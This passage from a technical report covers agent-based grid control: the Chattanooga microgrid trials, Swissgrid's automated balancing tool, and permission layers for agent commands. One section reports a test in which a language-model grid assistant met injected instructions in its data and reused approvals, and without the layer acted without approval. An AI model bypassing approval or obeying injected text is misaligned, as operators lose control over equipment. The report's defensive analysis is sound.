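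| | 12. Receive false data | Laboratory | Agents discounted the false value but had no reason to act |

The steady-state events tested whether the agents could work within the utility's normal procedures. The middle group tested how the agents controlled the microgrids, and the last group tested how they handled common faults.

The team ran the failure events in the laboratory to protect the utility's grid, because they did not know, for instance, how the other controllers would react when one lost contact. Some conditions would have been unacceptable in the field anyway. Fully testing voltage support would have meant starting a voltage collapse on the transmission grid, and fully testing how microgrids join up in a blackout would have meant cutting off customers. The drawback was that the laboratory's microgrids had no electrical connection to Chattanooga's.

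### One closed-loop voltage adjustment

In Event 8 the agents changed the voltage on a working distribution grid. The voltage was normal that day, so the team raised the agents' lower threshold from 0.95 to 1.02 per unit to make them treat it as low. The team made this change in a separate copy of the software. They stopped the normal copy, waited five minutes to check that everything was stable, started the modified copy, and restored the original afterwards.

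The agents were limited to 500 of the battery's nominal 1,250 kilovars, a voltage change of about 1 volt and three adjustments. The voltage change is presumably measured on the 120-volt scale that American utilities use for customers' supply, so it would be about 0.8%. At the operators' request, the developers set the gain so that the agents would reach their maximum within two adjustments.

Before the agents took over, engineers ordered 400 kilovars from the battery by hand and saw the voltage rise by around 0.5 volts. Any such pilot should include this test, because engineers can use the result to estimate which cap will take effect first. If the response is proportional, 500 kilovars would raise the voltage by about 0.6 volts, so the power cap would take effect before the voltage cap. The full 1,250 kilovars would raise it by about 1.6 volts, well over the voltage cap.

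The agents then agreed on a reactive power setting, the controller passed it to the battery, and the voltage rose as intended. Washington State University's *Field demonstration of networked microgrid distributed control technologies* calls this the first time a group of microgrid controllers had used a consensus algorithm to jointly control the voltage of an operating primary distribution system.

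One activation is very weak evidence of reliability, because a single success in a single trial gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The agents also had little disagreement to resolve, because laboratory staff set the simulated voltage to match the reading from Chattanooga. Only one battery could affect the Chattanooga circuit, so several agents could not have overcorrected its voltage together. The demonstration showed that the sequence from measurement to agreement to command works on real equipment, but it did not test group oscillation in the field.

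### A missing tag and a blocked restart

In Event 5, an operator placed a hot-line tag, a safety tag used when a crew works on or near a live line, on an open recloser at 11:50. A colleague then told the microgrid controller to close the recloser, and the controller rejected the command. But the tag did not appear on the other devices that should have received it. A new tag did not appear on all of them until 14:02, after Oak Ridge staff had made a correction.

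The missing tag matters more than the successful refusal, because an agent that doesn't know about a tag could energize the line from the other end. The event tested only a command sent to the tagged recloser. The plan also included checking that controllers could distinguish a hot-line tag from a line clearance, in which the crew works on a dead line, but the recorded steps include only the hot-line tag.

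Event 9 tested a black start, in which a microgrid restarts without help from the main grid. Staff disconnected the operations centre's microgrid at 14:43, expecting the controller to restore its supply, but someone had left the controller in safe mode, which blocked the restart. The microgrid started after the team found the mistake and removed the block. In a real outage at night, the building might have stayed dark until someone checked the controller. Staff would probably have caught the mistake if they had read through a list of every controller's mode before each test.

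Event 4 involved a similar but smaller problem. A controller had to switch a recloser from one of its four stored protection profiles to another. The command failed, and after the team installed a new version of the software, it failed again because of a fault in the program that translates between the agents' messages and the recloser's protocol. The command eventually worked. None of these three problems came from the consensus algorithm, and simulating the algorithm alone would not have revealed them.

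### Discounting the wrong microgrid

Event 10 tested whether the agents could recognize a faulty sensor. Laboratory staff lowered the simulated voltage to 0.95 per unit and added 10% random noise to one voltage reading at one laboratory microgrid. Closer inspection showed that the agents had discounted the utility's own microgrid, although the first entry in the results recorded that they had discounted the correct one.

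The reading from the utility's microgrid was accurate, but it looked like an outlier because the real voltage in Chattanooga had not fallen along with the simulated voltage at Oak Ridge. Better filtering could not have solved this, since the agents were comparing readings from two unconnected grids as if they belonged to one.

For the second run, the team left out the utility's microgrid. The agents failed to detect the noisy microgrid, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to the small number of controllers and to thresholds that were too loose. For the third run, the team tightened the thresholds and replaced the random noise with a constant error of 10%, and the agents detected the faulty microgrid.

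A short calculation shows why small groups have this problem. The algorithm measures how far each reading lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{|x_i - \bar{x}|}{\sigma}$$

A false reading also increases the standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the reading look less extreme. With $n$ equally weighted agents, $z$ can never exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. Suppose three agents read 1.00 per unit and a fourth reads 1.10. The average is 1.025, the standard deviation is 0.043 and the false reading's $z$ is 1.73. If the fourth agent reads 1.50, its $z$ is still 1.73. A filter that rejects readings more than two standard deviations from the average would never reject anything in a group of four. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the filter needs at least 11 agents before it can reject a reading.

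Tightening the threshold makes the filter reject more healthy agents. If four healthy agents differ only by random measurement noise and the threshold is 1.5, the filter will reject one of them in about 54% of rounds. For a small group, it would be better to compare each reading with the median and allow a fixed difference based on sensor accuracy, such as 0.03 per unit.

Under the plan's stopping rule, the team would end the test if the agents failed to identify the faulty sensor and began recommending changes based on its data. The results don't mention any such recommendations, so the rule allowed the team to continue. But the team changed the membership, the thresholds and the fault before the agents succeeded, so the third run is best counted as the first success of a new configuration, after two failures of earlier ones.

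### The false-data test

Event 12 was supposed to show that the agents would still choose sensible settings when one of them reported a false voltage. According to the plan, the true voltage would drop to 0.95 per unit while one microgrid reported 1.05, hiding the dip from the group. In the test, staff instead multiplied one microgrid's reading by 0.95, which made it falsely low. The agents discounted the reading and determined that no support was needed.

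The agents stayed in normal mode and made no changes to reactive power, so the test could not show whether their settings would have remained sound. It also could not isolate the effect of the filter, because the agents act only when most of them see a low voltage, and a single false low reading might have done nothing even without a filter. The original plan, which was a harder test, still needs to be carried out.

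The records of Event 11 have a similar gap. One part of the final report describes the remaining agents as being in normal mode after they lost contact with a microgrid, and another describes them as being in support mode. The difference is important because losing a member matters much less while the others are only monitoring.

### Judging the result

The project's final report describes problems in four of the 12 events, and a fifth departed from the plan in a way that removed its main purpose. The report still calls the project a success, and Kevin Schneider, who led it, told Washington State University that the demonstration was "extremely successful with each of the events executed as planned".

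The project was a proof of concept, and the positive verdict is fair if one judges it by its goals, which were to get microgrid controllers exchanging data directly, run consensus algorithms on commercial hardware and develop ways for groups of microgrids to support the grid. To decide whether to let such agents run unattended, a utility would need to repeat the tag, noise and false-data events first, and then collect many more activations of the voltage support. It would also need a separate test of microgrids joining up during a blackout, which the project only simulated offline.

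Some of the project's lessons would help any pilot. Schneider and colleagues advise consulting operating staff during development so that the result is practical. They also found that standard tools for managing software containers did not handle program errors or the order in which programs must start and stop. This problem grows with each site the utility adds.

### From unused advice to automatic operation at Swissgrid

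Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, moved to closed-loop control much faster. Its Optimizer is one of the better documented cases of AI in a control room moving from giving advice to acting automatically, but it is a single tool, so it provides no evidence about coordination between agents.

The tool buys balancing energy, which covers the gap between planned and actual supply. Secondary energy responds automatically within seconds but is expensive. Tertiary energy is usually cheaper, but someone has to order it in 15-minute blocks. If they order too little, secondary energy has to cover the rest, and if they order too much, they pay for a correction in the opposite direction, called a counter-activation. The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance up to two hours ahead and determines how much to order.

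Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) dates the first trial to November 2023 and the advisory version to May 2024. Operators hardly used the advisory version. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, they doubted that a machine could do better than people with decades of experience, and the tool took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help increase its use. The teams involved then decided to try full automation, started planning it in January 2025 and had it running in May.

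Here the effort of using the advice was an argument for automating it, whereas automation is usually justified by heavy use of the advice. That can be reasonable for a purchasing tool, because a poor order mostly costs money and the automatic reserve covers moderate errors. It would be a bad precedent for agents that operate switches. Steiner is Swissgrid's communication manager, and he doesn't say what limits the tool had to respect at launch. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes its practical use to date as a pilot application, with operators keeping an overview.

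By November 2025 the tool was making 96% of activations. Swissgrid reported that the average forecast error had fallen from 81 to 51 MW and projected that yearly costs would fall from €256 million to €198 million. The tool used about 26% more of the slower products and 28% less secondary energy than the operators had. Counter-activations rose by about 10%, which Swissgrid accepts because the strategy is cheaper overall.

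### What the regulator's figures add

Switzerland's electricity regulator, ElCom, publishes independent figures. The table uses ElCom's *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary energy | 339 GWh, CHF 111.9 million | 259 GWh, CHF 67.4 million |
| Tertiary energy | 772 GWh, CHF 128.8 million | 902 GWh, CHF 109.9 million |
| Total | 1,111 GWh, CHF 240.6 million | 1,161 GWh, CHF 177.3 million |

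Costs fell by 26%, but little of the saving came from the shift from secondary to tertiary energy, which is the change one would expect from the tool. At 2024's average prices, the amounts bought in 2025 would have cost about CHF 236 million, CHF 5 million less than in 2024. The other CHF 59 million or so came from lower unit prices. The tool may have helped lower these prices by avoiding the most expensive offers, but it ran for only part of the year, and other things also changed.

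One was a price cap of €1,000 per megawatt-hour on secondary energy, introduced in March 2025. In its analysis of the secondary energy market, ElCom found that the cap had held costs down by limiting price peaks. Imbalances above 800 MW also became rarer, falling from 97 quarter-hours in 2024 to 24 in 2025, according to ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026). These imbalances arise from the market's errors before the tool acts, so the decline can't be attributed to it. The decline matters a great deal for cost, because about 7.5% of the time accounted for half of 2025's balancing costs.

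The season may also have made the forecasts look more accurate. The imbalance varied about 25% less in August and September 2025 than in the volatile months before the tool took over. If Swissgrid compared the operators' spring forecasts with the autopilot's summer forecasts, part of the drop in forecast error came from calmer weather.

In a later, more cautious statement, Swissgrid (2026) reports a 22% fall in secondary energy activations over the first ten months of 2025 and credits the AI tool with only part of it. A utility planning a similar pilot could judge the tool's contribution more clearly by having operators and the tool forecast the same quarter-hours, or by randomly assigning each week to one or the other. Because so much of the cost falls in so few hours, the comparison would have to run for many months.

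### When other parties start to react

In January 2026 Switzerland changed how it charges companies for imbalances. Under the new rules, a company can earn money by deliberately deviating from its schedule in the direction that helps the grid. Swissgrid's developers had warned that this could make the tool overshoot. For example, if the tool forecasts a shortage of 300 MW and orders 300 MW to cover it, but traders also add 200 MW in response, the grid ends up with a surplus of 200 MW. This is a form of the oscillation problem from the requirements stage, with companies in place of agents. For this reason, Swissgrid favoured small steps by the companies in its analysis before the change.

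Loser (2026) reports in *Active Balancing Meeting* that the grid's overall need for balancing energy fell by about 40% compared with 2024 and 2025, but the remaining imbalance became harder to predict. It changed direction 23.5 times a day instead of 19.7, and its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value follows the one before, fell from 0.85 to 0.72. The simplest kind of forecast, which uses only the previous value, can predict a share of the variation equal to the square of the autocorrelation, so that share fell from 72% to 52%.

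About three quarters of the traders' volume helped the grid, but in at least one case a position that went against the grid's needs worsened a bad situation and used up all the secondary energy. Swissgrid had prepared by automatically selecting the most accurate forecasting model, developing a model that can specialize in particular data, and making the tool more cautious about orders that might need expensive correction. Swissgrid also wants data on traders' positions.

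A successful pilot under the old rules would not have justified giving the controller the same authority under the new ones. A utility should therefore treat changes in other people's behaviour as a reason to go back a stage, even if the software has not changed.

### Other field trials

Field trials of coordinated agents predate the current interest in AI. In the Olympic Peninsula project in Washington State in 2006 and 2007, thermostats and other equipment at about 110 homes bid for electricity in a market that cleared every five minutes. PowerMatcher, developed in the Netherlands, used a similar market with software agents for heating systems and appliances, including in a group of about 25 homes near Groningen. Both coordinated the agents through a price set by a central auction, so they are better evidence for market-based control than for control by direct agreement between agents.

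Swissgrid is also running a pilot in which pools of solar plants reduce their output on request. Six companies bundle the 75 plants, which range from 63 kW to 4.9 MW. By mid-August 2025 the pools had responded in 155 quarter-hours, but these fell on only 22 days, so they amount to far fewer than 155 independent trials. Swissgrid reports unstable communications, missing ramps (the gradual changes in output the grid expects) and plants that cut more than requested. A multi-agent controller would depend on the same kind of equipment, although the pilot does not use autonomous agents.

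There is less evidence on microgrids that join together. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental and energy research programmes, tested commercial controllers that connect and separate neighbouring microgrids, and found that they met the minimum performance requirements. Projects also sometimes replace field trials with other plans. According to SEPA (2023), an association of electricity companies, the partners in an earlier federal project with Duke Energy carried its concepts into Citadels instead of running a final field demonstration.

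The next trial in Chattanooga should be a harder test than the first. Microgrid Knowledge's *Tennessee Municipal Utility Preps for National Lab Microgrid Controls Demonstration Project* (2026) describes five microgrids at two sites, with about 58 megawatt-hours of added storage and enough capacity to support more than 1,000 homes in an outage. The new control platform will let a microgrid's boundary expand or shrink as needed. Oak Ridge plans to begin the demonstration in 2027. With several real microgrids on the utility's own grid, the team could test how controllers affect one another through the voltage, which the 2022 demonstration could not do.

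## Connecting agents to SCADA and limiting their commands

Three of the problems at Chattanooga arose between the agents and the equipment: a failed protocol translation, a safety tag that did not reach every device, and a forgotten safe mode. A utility can guard this connection with a permission layer, software that blocks commands outside approved limits. The layer protects the grid only if the agents have no other route to the equipment, so only the layer should hold the passwords and keys for the switches.

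### One switching command, step by step

Suppose two neighbouring distribution circuits, separated by an open switch, S, can each carry 500 amperes. Circuit 1 is carrying 480 amperes and circuit 2 is carrying 300. The agent for circuit 1 proposes to move 120 amperes of demand to circuit 2 by closing S and then opening another switch, T, further back along circuit 1. The circuits would then carry 360 and 420 amperes. The customers between S and T would keep their supply during the transfer because both circuits would briefly feed them.

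Schneider and colleagues tested the same sequence at Chattanooga, where the microgrid controller opened the second recloser three minutes after closing the first.

In the invented example, the permission layer makes seven checks before it sends the command to close S, and an eighth afterwards:

| Check | Condition for passing | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request has a valid digital signature from circuit 1's agent and is not a copy of an earlier one | Reject it and alert the security team |
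| Authority over the device | S is on this agent's list, and no operator has taken S over | Reject it; alert the operator if the agent keeps trying |
| Safety tag | There is no tag on S, on T or on any line the action could energize | Reject it; only staff can clear a tag |
| Age of data | Every reading is less than 10 seconds old | Request new readings once, then reject |
| Predicted voltage and loading | Voltages stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit and both circuits below 500 amperes, during and after the switching | Reject it or substitute an allowed action |
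| Rate limit | S has operated fewer than four times today | Refer the request to the operator |
| Conflict | No other pending command affects either circuit | Wait, then repeat all the checks |
| Confirmation | S reports that it is closed, and current flows through it | Keep T closed and find out what S did |

Each agent needs its own identity. If ten agents share a password, the utility can't shut out a faulty one without shutting out the other nine. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, recommends logging an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so an investigator could tell whether an agent or a person closed S. International guidance on AI agents from May 2026 also calls for distinct identities and continuous authentication,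 according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. However, a valid signature proves only who sent a request, and a faulty or hostile agent can sign a dangerous request.

The layer should read safety tags directly from SCADA, because an agent's own copy may be incomplete, as it was at Chattanooga. It should also repeat the tag and data checks just before sending the command, because a crew may have started work while the layer was calculating voltages or waiting for another command to finish.

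A rejection should include the reason. At Chattanooga, a message naming the leftover safe mode would probably have saved the team time.

The agent needs confirmation that S has closed before it opens T. Otherwise, if S failed to close, opening T would cut off supply to the customers between them. A reply that S has accepted the command isn't enough, since the mechanism may still jam. If S closes but T then fails to open, the circuits stay connected, and the layer should reopen S to restore the original arrangement.

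### DNP3, IEC 61850 and OpenFMB

The command has to reach S in a form its controller can read. North American distribution utilities use the DNP3 protocol for equipment such as line sensors and capacitors, while most solar and battery controllers use Modbus.

DNP3 carries measurements to the control room and commands back. It can send a command in two steps. The first message selects S and the action "close", and the device sends this selection back. The second message is the command to operate, which the device carries out only if the two messages match and the second arrives in time. This catches a garbled message or a wrong device number, but S would still carry out a well-formed command that overloads circuit 2. Basic DNP3 also does not verify who sent a message. A secure version exists, but a utility with older equipment may have to protect the link another way.

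IEC 61850 is a family of standards used mainly in substations. It gives equipment and functions standard names, so software from different manufacturers can identify the same breaker. It also defines GOOSE messages, which a device broadcasts over the substation's network within a few milliseconds, for example to tell other relays that a breaker has failed to open. These messages suit protection, and agents usually have no reason to send them but may benefit from reading them.

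OpenFMB (Open Field Message Bus) lets controllers near the equipment exchange data without going through the control room. The North American Energy Standards Board adopted it as a standard in 2016. Software adapters translate DNP3, Modbus and other protocols into a common format, and each controller publishes messages that others can subscribe to. OpenFMB separates readings, statuses, events and controls, so a utility could let an agent read every voltage on a circuit but send controls only to its own battery.

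Each adapter uses a configuration file to match names in one protocol to names in the other. A wrong entry could send the command for S to the switch next to it, after the permission layer had checked the effect of closing S. At Chattanooga, the team compared the values in SCADA with the messages the adapters published. Testers need to check commands too, by operating each switch under safe conditions and confirming that the right one moves.

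### Through SCADA or directly between agents

If agents send their commands through SCADA, the operator can see each one alongside the usual alarms and tags, and can stop all the agents by disabling their access. However, where SCADA reads each device every few seconds, a full cycle of measurement, command and confirmation may take ten seconds or more. That is fast enough for S, which operates a few times a day at most, but too slow for agents that adjust voltage several times a second. The agents would also depend on the control room, so a SCADA failure would stop them all.

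Agents that send commands directly to one another's equipment can act faster and keep working when the control room is unreachable. But the operator may see only that a switch has closed, not the request or the reason for it. The operator also needs to be able to stop each agent through a route separate from the agents' own message server, in case that server fails.

In Chattanooga, microgrid controllers exchanged information with one another but not control signals, and each device communicated only with the controller of its own microgrid. A faulty agent could therefore send its neighbours false information but could not operate their switches. The utility's distribution management system supervised the controllers through SCADA. Staff could override an agent's operating mode, and in one test they switched the utility's microgrid controller into support mode and back.

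The operator has less control over privately owned microgrids, which the utility's central system can't reach in this design. If a private microgrid causes problems, the operator's last resort is to open the switch that connects it to the grid. This also removes any power the microgrid was supplying, so the utility should check beforehand that the circuit can cope without that power.

For most utilities, a mixture of SCADA and direct messaging seems best. Switching commands can go through SCADA, because a mistake in switching can do a lot of harm and a delay of a few seconds usually does little. Inverters can respond to direct messages between agents, within a range that the operator sets through SCADA and that expires unless the operator renews it.

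Connecting agents to SCADA creates a security risk if the agents run on an office network or in the cloud. CISA recommends designs in which the control network sends data out and outside software has no permanent access to it. But an agent that issues commands has to get them into the control network. One solution is for the agent to put its request on a server between the two networks. Software on the control network then collects the request, checks it and sends the command, so the agent never connects to SCADA directly.

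### When a link fails

Every device needs a fallback that works without outside messages. A switch can normally stay in its current position. An inverter can return gradually to fixed local settings, at a slightly different time from its neighbours so that they don't all change at once.

Commands should also expire. If the command to close S is valid for 30 seconds and the radio link fails for an hour, the switch will ignore the command when it arrives. Once the link recovers, the agent should read the grid's state before it proposes anything new.

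The hardest case is a link that fails after the command is sent but before the confirmation arrives, because the layer then can't tell whether S has closed. Repeating the command could be dangerous, because S may have closed onto a damaged line and opened again to protect it, in which case a second attempt would feed the fault again. The layer should leave T closed, wait for a reading from S or its neighbours, and tell the operator that the position of S is unknown.

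A broken link can also split a group of agents in two. On the circuit with microgrids A, B and C, the agents may together supply at most 400 kilovars. If A loses contact with B and C, each side may operate as if the other has stopped. A could then supply 400 kilovars while B and C supply another 400, which is twice the limit. In the Chattanooga design, an agent that loses its microgrid controller stops publishing its mode, and the others leave it out of the group. But they cannot tell whether its battery is still running.

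Fixed shares avoid this problem. If the utility divides the 400 kilovars in proportion to spare capacity, A may use up to 222 on its own, B 133 and C 44. The total stays within the limit no matter how the group splits, although some capacity goes unused while the link is down.

If the permission layer fails, the agents should be unable to send any commands, but the operator must still be able to control the switches through SCADA. CISA recommends that utilities plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to practise this with both the agents and the permission layer switched off.

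### Replacing an unsafe command with an allowed one

Some permission layers do more than block. A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. For reactive power, the layer can look for the settings $Q_k$ that differ least from the requested settings $Q_k^{req}$ while respecting the limits:

$$\min_{Q} \sum_k \left(Q_k - Q_k^{req}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k s_k Q_k \le \Delta V_{max}, \quad 0 \le Q_k \le R_k$$

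Here $s_k$ is the voltage rise per kilovar from microgrid $k$, $\Delta V_{max}$ is the largest rise the utility accepts, and $R_k$ is the microgrid's spare capacity. On the invented circuit, $\Delta V_{max}$ is 0.02 per unit, which corresponds to the 400-kilovar limit.

Suppose microgrids A, B and C request 250, 150 and 50 kilovars. The total is 450, so the filter has to remove 50 to meet the 400-kilovar limit. The smallest change, as the formula measures it, takes 16.7 from each and leaves 233, 133 and 33. C loses a third of its contribution and A only 7%. If the utility wants every microgrid to give up the same proportion, the filter can instead multiply each request by 400/450, which gives 222, 133 and 44. Both results are safe, so the choice is about fairness, which matters when the microgrids have different owners.

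The filter has to report to the agents how it changed their commands. Otherwise, agents that adjust their gains based on the voltage response may keep raising the gains, as they could in shadow mode, and overcorrect once the limit no longer applies.

A switch can only be open or closed, so the layer can't make a small adjustment to the command for S. It needs a list of alternatives, such as discharging a battery on circuit 1 or referring the problem to the operator. Doing nothing is a poor default if circuit 1 is about to exceed its limit. The log should record both the original request and the replacement, because otherwise the layer could correct a faulty agent every day without anyone noticing the fault.

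### When the check itself is wrong

A safety filter can permit unsafe commands if its model of the grid is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that it takes 200 kilovars to raise the voltage by 0.01 per unit, but on the real circuit it takes only 150. The filter still permits 400 kilovars, which raises the voltage by 0.027 per unit and exceeds the limit. A manual test like the one before the Chattanooga voltage adjustment would catch such an error.

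Old measurements cause similar mistakes. If the sensor on circuit 2 is frozen at 300 amperes and the true current is 400, the layer predicts 420 after the switching, but the real current will be 520. The age check won't catch this if the sensor puts a new timestamp on the old value. A moderate safety margin, such as a limit of 475 amperes instead of 500, wouldn't catch it either. Comparing the circuit readings with the total current at the substation could reveal the missing 100 amperes.

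Two commands that are each safe alone can also overload a circuit together. Suppose an agent on a third circuit also requests to move 120 amperes to circuit 2. For each request alone, the layer calculates that circuit 2 will carry 420 amperes, so it approves both, and the circuit ends up with 540. To prevent this, the layer must treat an approved command as if already in effect. The second calculation then starts from 420 amperes, and the layer rejects the second request. This requires one shared record of all pending commands on a circuit, even if the agents otherwise work without a central controller.

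The layer can also be too strict and reject a command that would have relieved an overload, so tightening the limits doesn't always make the grid safer. The utility should review rejected commands as well as accepted ones. The layer should use a different grid model or solver from the agents so that one mistake doesn't affect both.

### A permission layer on a model of the Greek grid

The most detailed test of a permission layer for a language model in grid work comes from Mylonas and colleagues. They used a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model with 35 buses and 46 lines that is supplied with measurements. The actions that needed approval were simulating line outages and producing two types of forecast, and no command could reach a real switch. The test involved only one assistant, so it provides no evidence about conflicts between agents.

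The layer enforced four rules:

- The assistant could run only nine approved tools.
- It could take only a limited number of steps per request, normally five.
- It needed an operator's approval for the three tools with effects outside the analysis.
- Every number in its results had to come from a tool or from the checked inputs to one.

The layer enforced the last rule by giving each result a label, such as F1. The language model could refer to a result only by its label, and the layer filled in the value, unit and time. If the model wrote a number itself, the layer withheld the model's answer and showed a standard summary of the tool's results instead.

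Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, 1,416 runs in all. Some tasks included corrupted measurements, instructions hidden in the data or attempts to reuse an old approval. The first three rules held in every run, and the fourth, on numbers, held in all 796 runs that ended in an answer, the only runs to which it applied. By the 3/n rule, 1,416 runs without a violation would put the violation rate below about 0.2% if the runs were independent, but they repeat the same 118 tasks. The researchers also assumed that no attacker could alter the layer itself.

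In a separate comparison, one of the models ran without the layer. It carried out the action without approval in all 45 runs that required approval, and the tools fully supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. These 45 runs show that the protection came from the layer, but they don't measure how often a model disobeys, because the tasks asked for these actions and nothing remained to block them. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model and the layer stayed in place, all four rules still held, but success on ordinary analysis tasks fell from 92.5% to 77.4%.

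Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds. Enforcement checked permissions and the form of each request without calculating how the request would affect the grid. The tools took another 162 milliseconds on average to retrieve data and run calculations. A layer that predicts voltages before it closes a switch would therefore take longer than 16 milliseconds, though probably much less time than the language model.

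In a longer series with one model, the assistant chose the wrong data, date, hour or number of records in 11 of 310 ordinary analysis runs, so its numbers could be valid but not the ones requested. In one case it reported solar power instead of wind. In three other runs it proposed the outage of one line when the task specified two. The layer held these proposals for approval, as designed, but a program acted as the operator in the tests, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the mistake. Similarly, a permission layer can confirm that closing S is allowed and safe, but not that S is the switch the operator meant.

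The approval method would suit real switching if the layer repeated its checks when the operator approves. Each approval works once and only for the exact action and inputs proposed, so an approval for S could not be used on another switch. But an approval expires after five minutes by default, and the data, which must be less than 10 seconds old, could be out of date by then.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that connects language-model agents to the grid simulator of RTE, the French transmission company. Picault and Goubet, who are researchers at RTE, suggest limiting tools by the user's role as well, so that people who operate the grid don't get the tools that planners use to change the network's structure. They also suggest that experts approve critical actions. The software is for grid studies, and they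 have not yet measured how well the agents perform.

### Official guidance

CISA's 2025 guidance is the most relevant official advice so far because it covers operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Compliance is voluntary, and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write the guidance.

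The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI does change controls, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person steps in. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In the switching example, a language-model agent could propose closing S, but conventional software would have to check the safety tag and the loading.

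The guidance is less definite about agents like those at Chattanooga. It focuses on machine learning and language models, although the agencies note it may also apply to other automation. It doesn't rule out closed-loop voltage control within tight limits, but a utility that lets agents act without approval should be ready to explain why its limits and fallback are sufficient.

CISA also advises utilities buying such systems to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to disable its AI features. If the agents depend on an outside connection, losing it could disable all of them at once, even while the utility's own network is working.

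Newer guidance on AI agents in general is more restrictive. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, and its international partners advised organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Switching a live circuit is not a low-risk task, so a utility that follows this advice would keep agents designed to do it in shadow or advisory mode for now.

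In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find loopholes that achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intent, especially where boundaries are poorly enforced. The rate limit in the switching example has such a loophole because it counts only the operations of S. An agent that has used its four operations could still move the same demand back and forth with a neighbouring switch. The limit should cover all switching on the circuit.

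## Showing operators what the agents are doing and why

A command can pass every check in the permission layer and still be a poor choice, for instance because the agents don't know that a factory is about to shut down. The operator may know, but can step in only if the screen makes the agents' plan clear in time. Operators need answers to five questions, applied here to the earlier plan to move 120 amperes of demand from circuit 1 to circuit 2:

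- What is about to happen? Switch S will close and then switch T will open, and nobody should lose supply.
- Why? Circuit 1 is carrying 480 of its permitted 500 amperes, and the forecast for 17:30 is 510.
- What else was possible? A battery on circuit 1 could discharge, or the agents could wait.
- How sure is the system? The forecast could be wrong by 20 amperes either way, so an overload is likely but not certain.
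- How can the operator reverse it? By closing T and then opening S. In the opposite order, the customers between the switches would lose supply.

The last answer, about whether the transfer can be reversed, can go out of date. The transfer leaves circuit 1 with 360 amperes, but if that demand then grows by 30 amperes, taking back the transferred 120 amperes would overload the circuit. The screen should show whether reversal is still possible as well as include a button for it.

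For agents that adjust voltage several times a second, the screen can show the group's aim, its limits and its total effect over the past few minutes instead of explaining each command.

### A screen for one action by several agents

Suppose microgrids A and B measure voltages of 0.93 and 0.94 per unit while C reports 1.05. The agents discount C because its reading is more than 0.03 from the median, and they prepare to raise the voltage with the same gain and spare capacity as in the first example. An operator might see this:

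| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | In 60 seconds A will supply 163 kilovars and B 98, for at most 15 minutes |
| Reason | A and B average 0.935 per unit, below the threshold of 0.95 |
| Expected result | A rises to 0.943 and B to 0.953 |
| Confidence | In 11 of 12 earlier activations, the rise was within 0.003 of the prediction |
| Discounted agent | C reads 0.11 above the median. If C counted, the average would be 0.973 and the group would do nothing |
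| Disagreement | B's agent proposed waiting, because it expects a large load to switch off at 17:00 |
| Alternatives | Wait until 17:00; raise the transformer's voltage setting |
| Reversal | "Stop" returns both inverters to their local settings over 30 seconds, and the voltage falls back |

The screen should display the line about C prominently because the whole action depends on it. At Chattanooga the agents discounted an accurate reading from the utility's own microgrid, and C's reading could also be accurate, for example if someone has moved C to another circuit. The screen should show an independent measurement, such as the voltage at the nearest substation, beside C's reading. Greying out C would suggest that the agents had established that it was wrong.

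A consensus algorithm outputs a single value, which can hide disagreement between agents. An average of 0.95 can come from three agents that all measure 0.95 or from readings of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Showing operators every small difference would soon make the screen unreadable, so a reasonable rule is to show a disagreement only when it could have changed the agents' action.

### Hypervision: tasks instead of alarms

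Control rooms have usually handled new systems by adding applications and screens. Each workstation at the Australian Energy Market Operator has seven screens, according to Monash University. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) argues that this approach stops being practical beyond about ten applications, because the operator has to connect all the information. The paper proposes hypervision, a single interface that combines alerts and advice and organizes them by task.

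Each task describes a problem, its priority and the time left to deal with it. It also lists related events, the people involved and the available actions with their expected effects, and later stores the decision. Operators can create tasks, reorder them or share them with a colleague.

Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who starts work at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in area 1 at 9:00, with three remedies available, and another in area 2 at 8:30. The only remedy for area 2 is a preventive action that takes so long to work that the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide. A display of present alarms would show nothing yet, because no line is overloaded. A display that sorted tasks by the deadline for acting would put area 2 first. The operator would then know to decide about area 2 right away, although the right decision would still be unclear because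 the forecast may be wrong and the action may affect area 1.

With several agents, the interface could show operators one task for each joint action instead of a message from every agent. With a single screen, operators may miss a task that has the wrong priority, so the ordinary alarms should remain available through SCADA, independently of the agents.

IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) describes InteractiveAI, an open-source assistant of this kind from a group that includes RTE and the French railway company SNCF. InteractiveAI is now part of AINETUS, an open-source project that is still at an early stage. Bessa's presentation of AINETUS shows that the assistant combines a live view of the grid, a timeline, notifications and suggestions that operators can adopt.

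### What makes an explanation faithful

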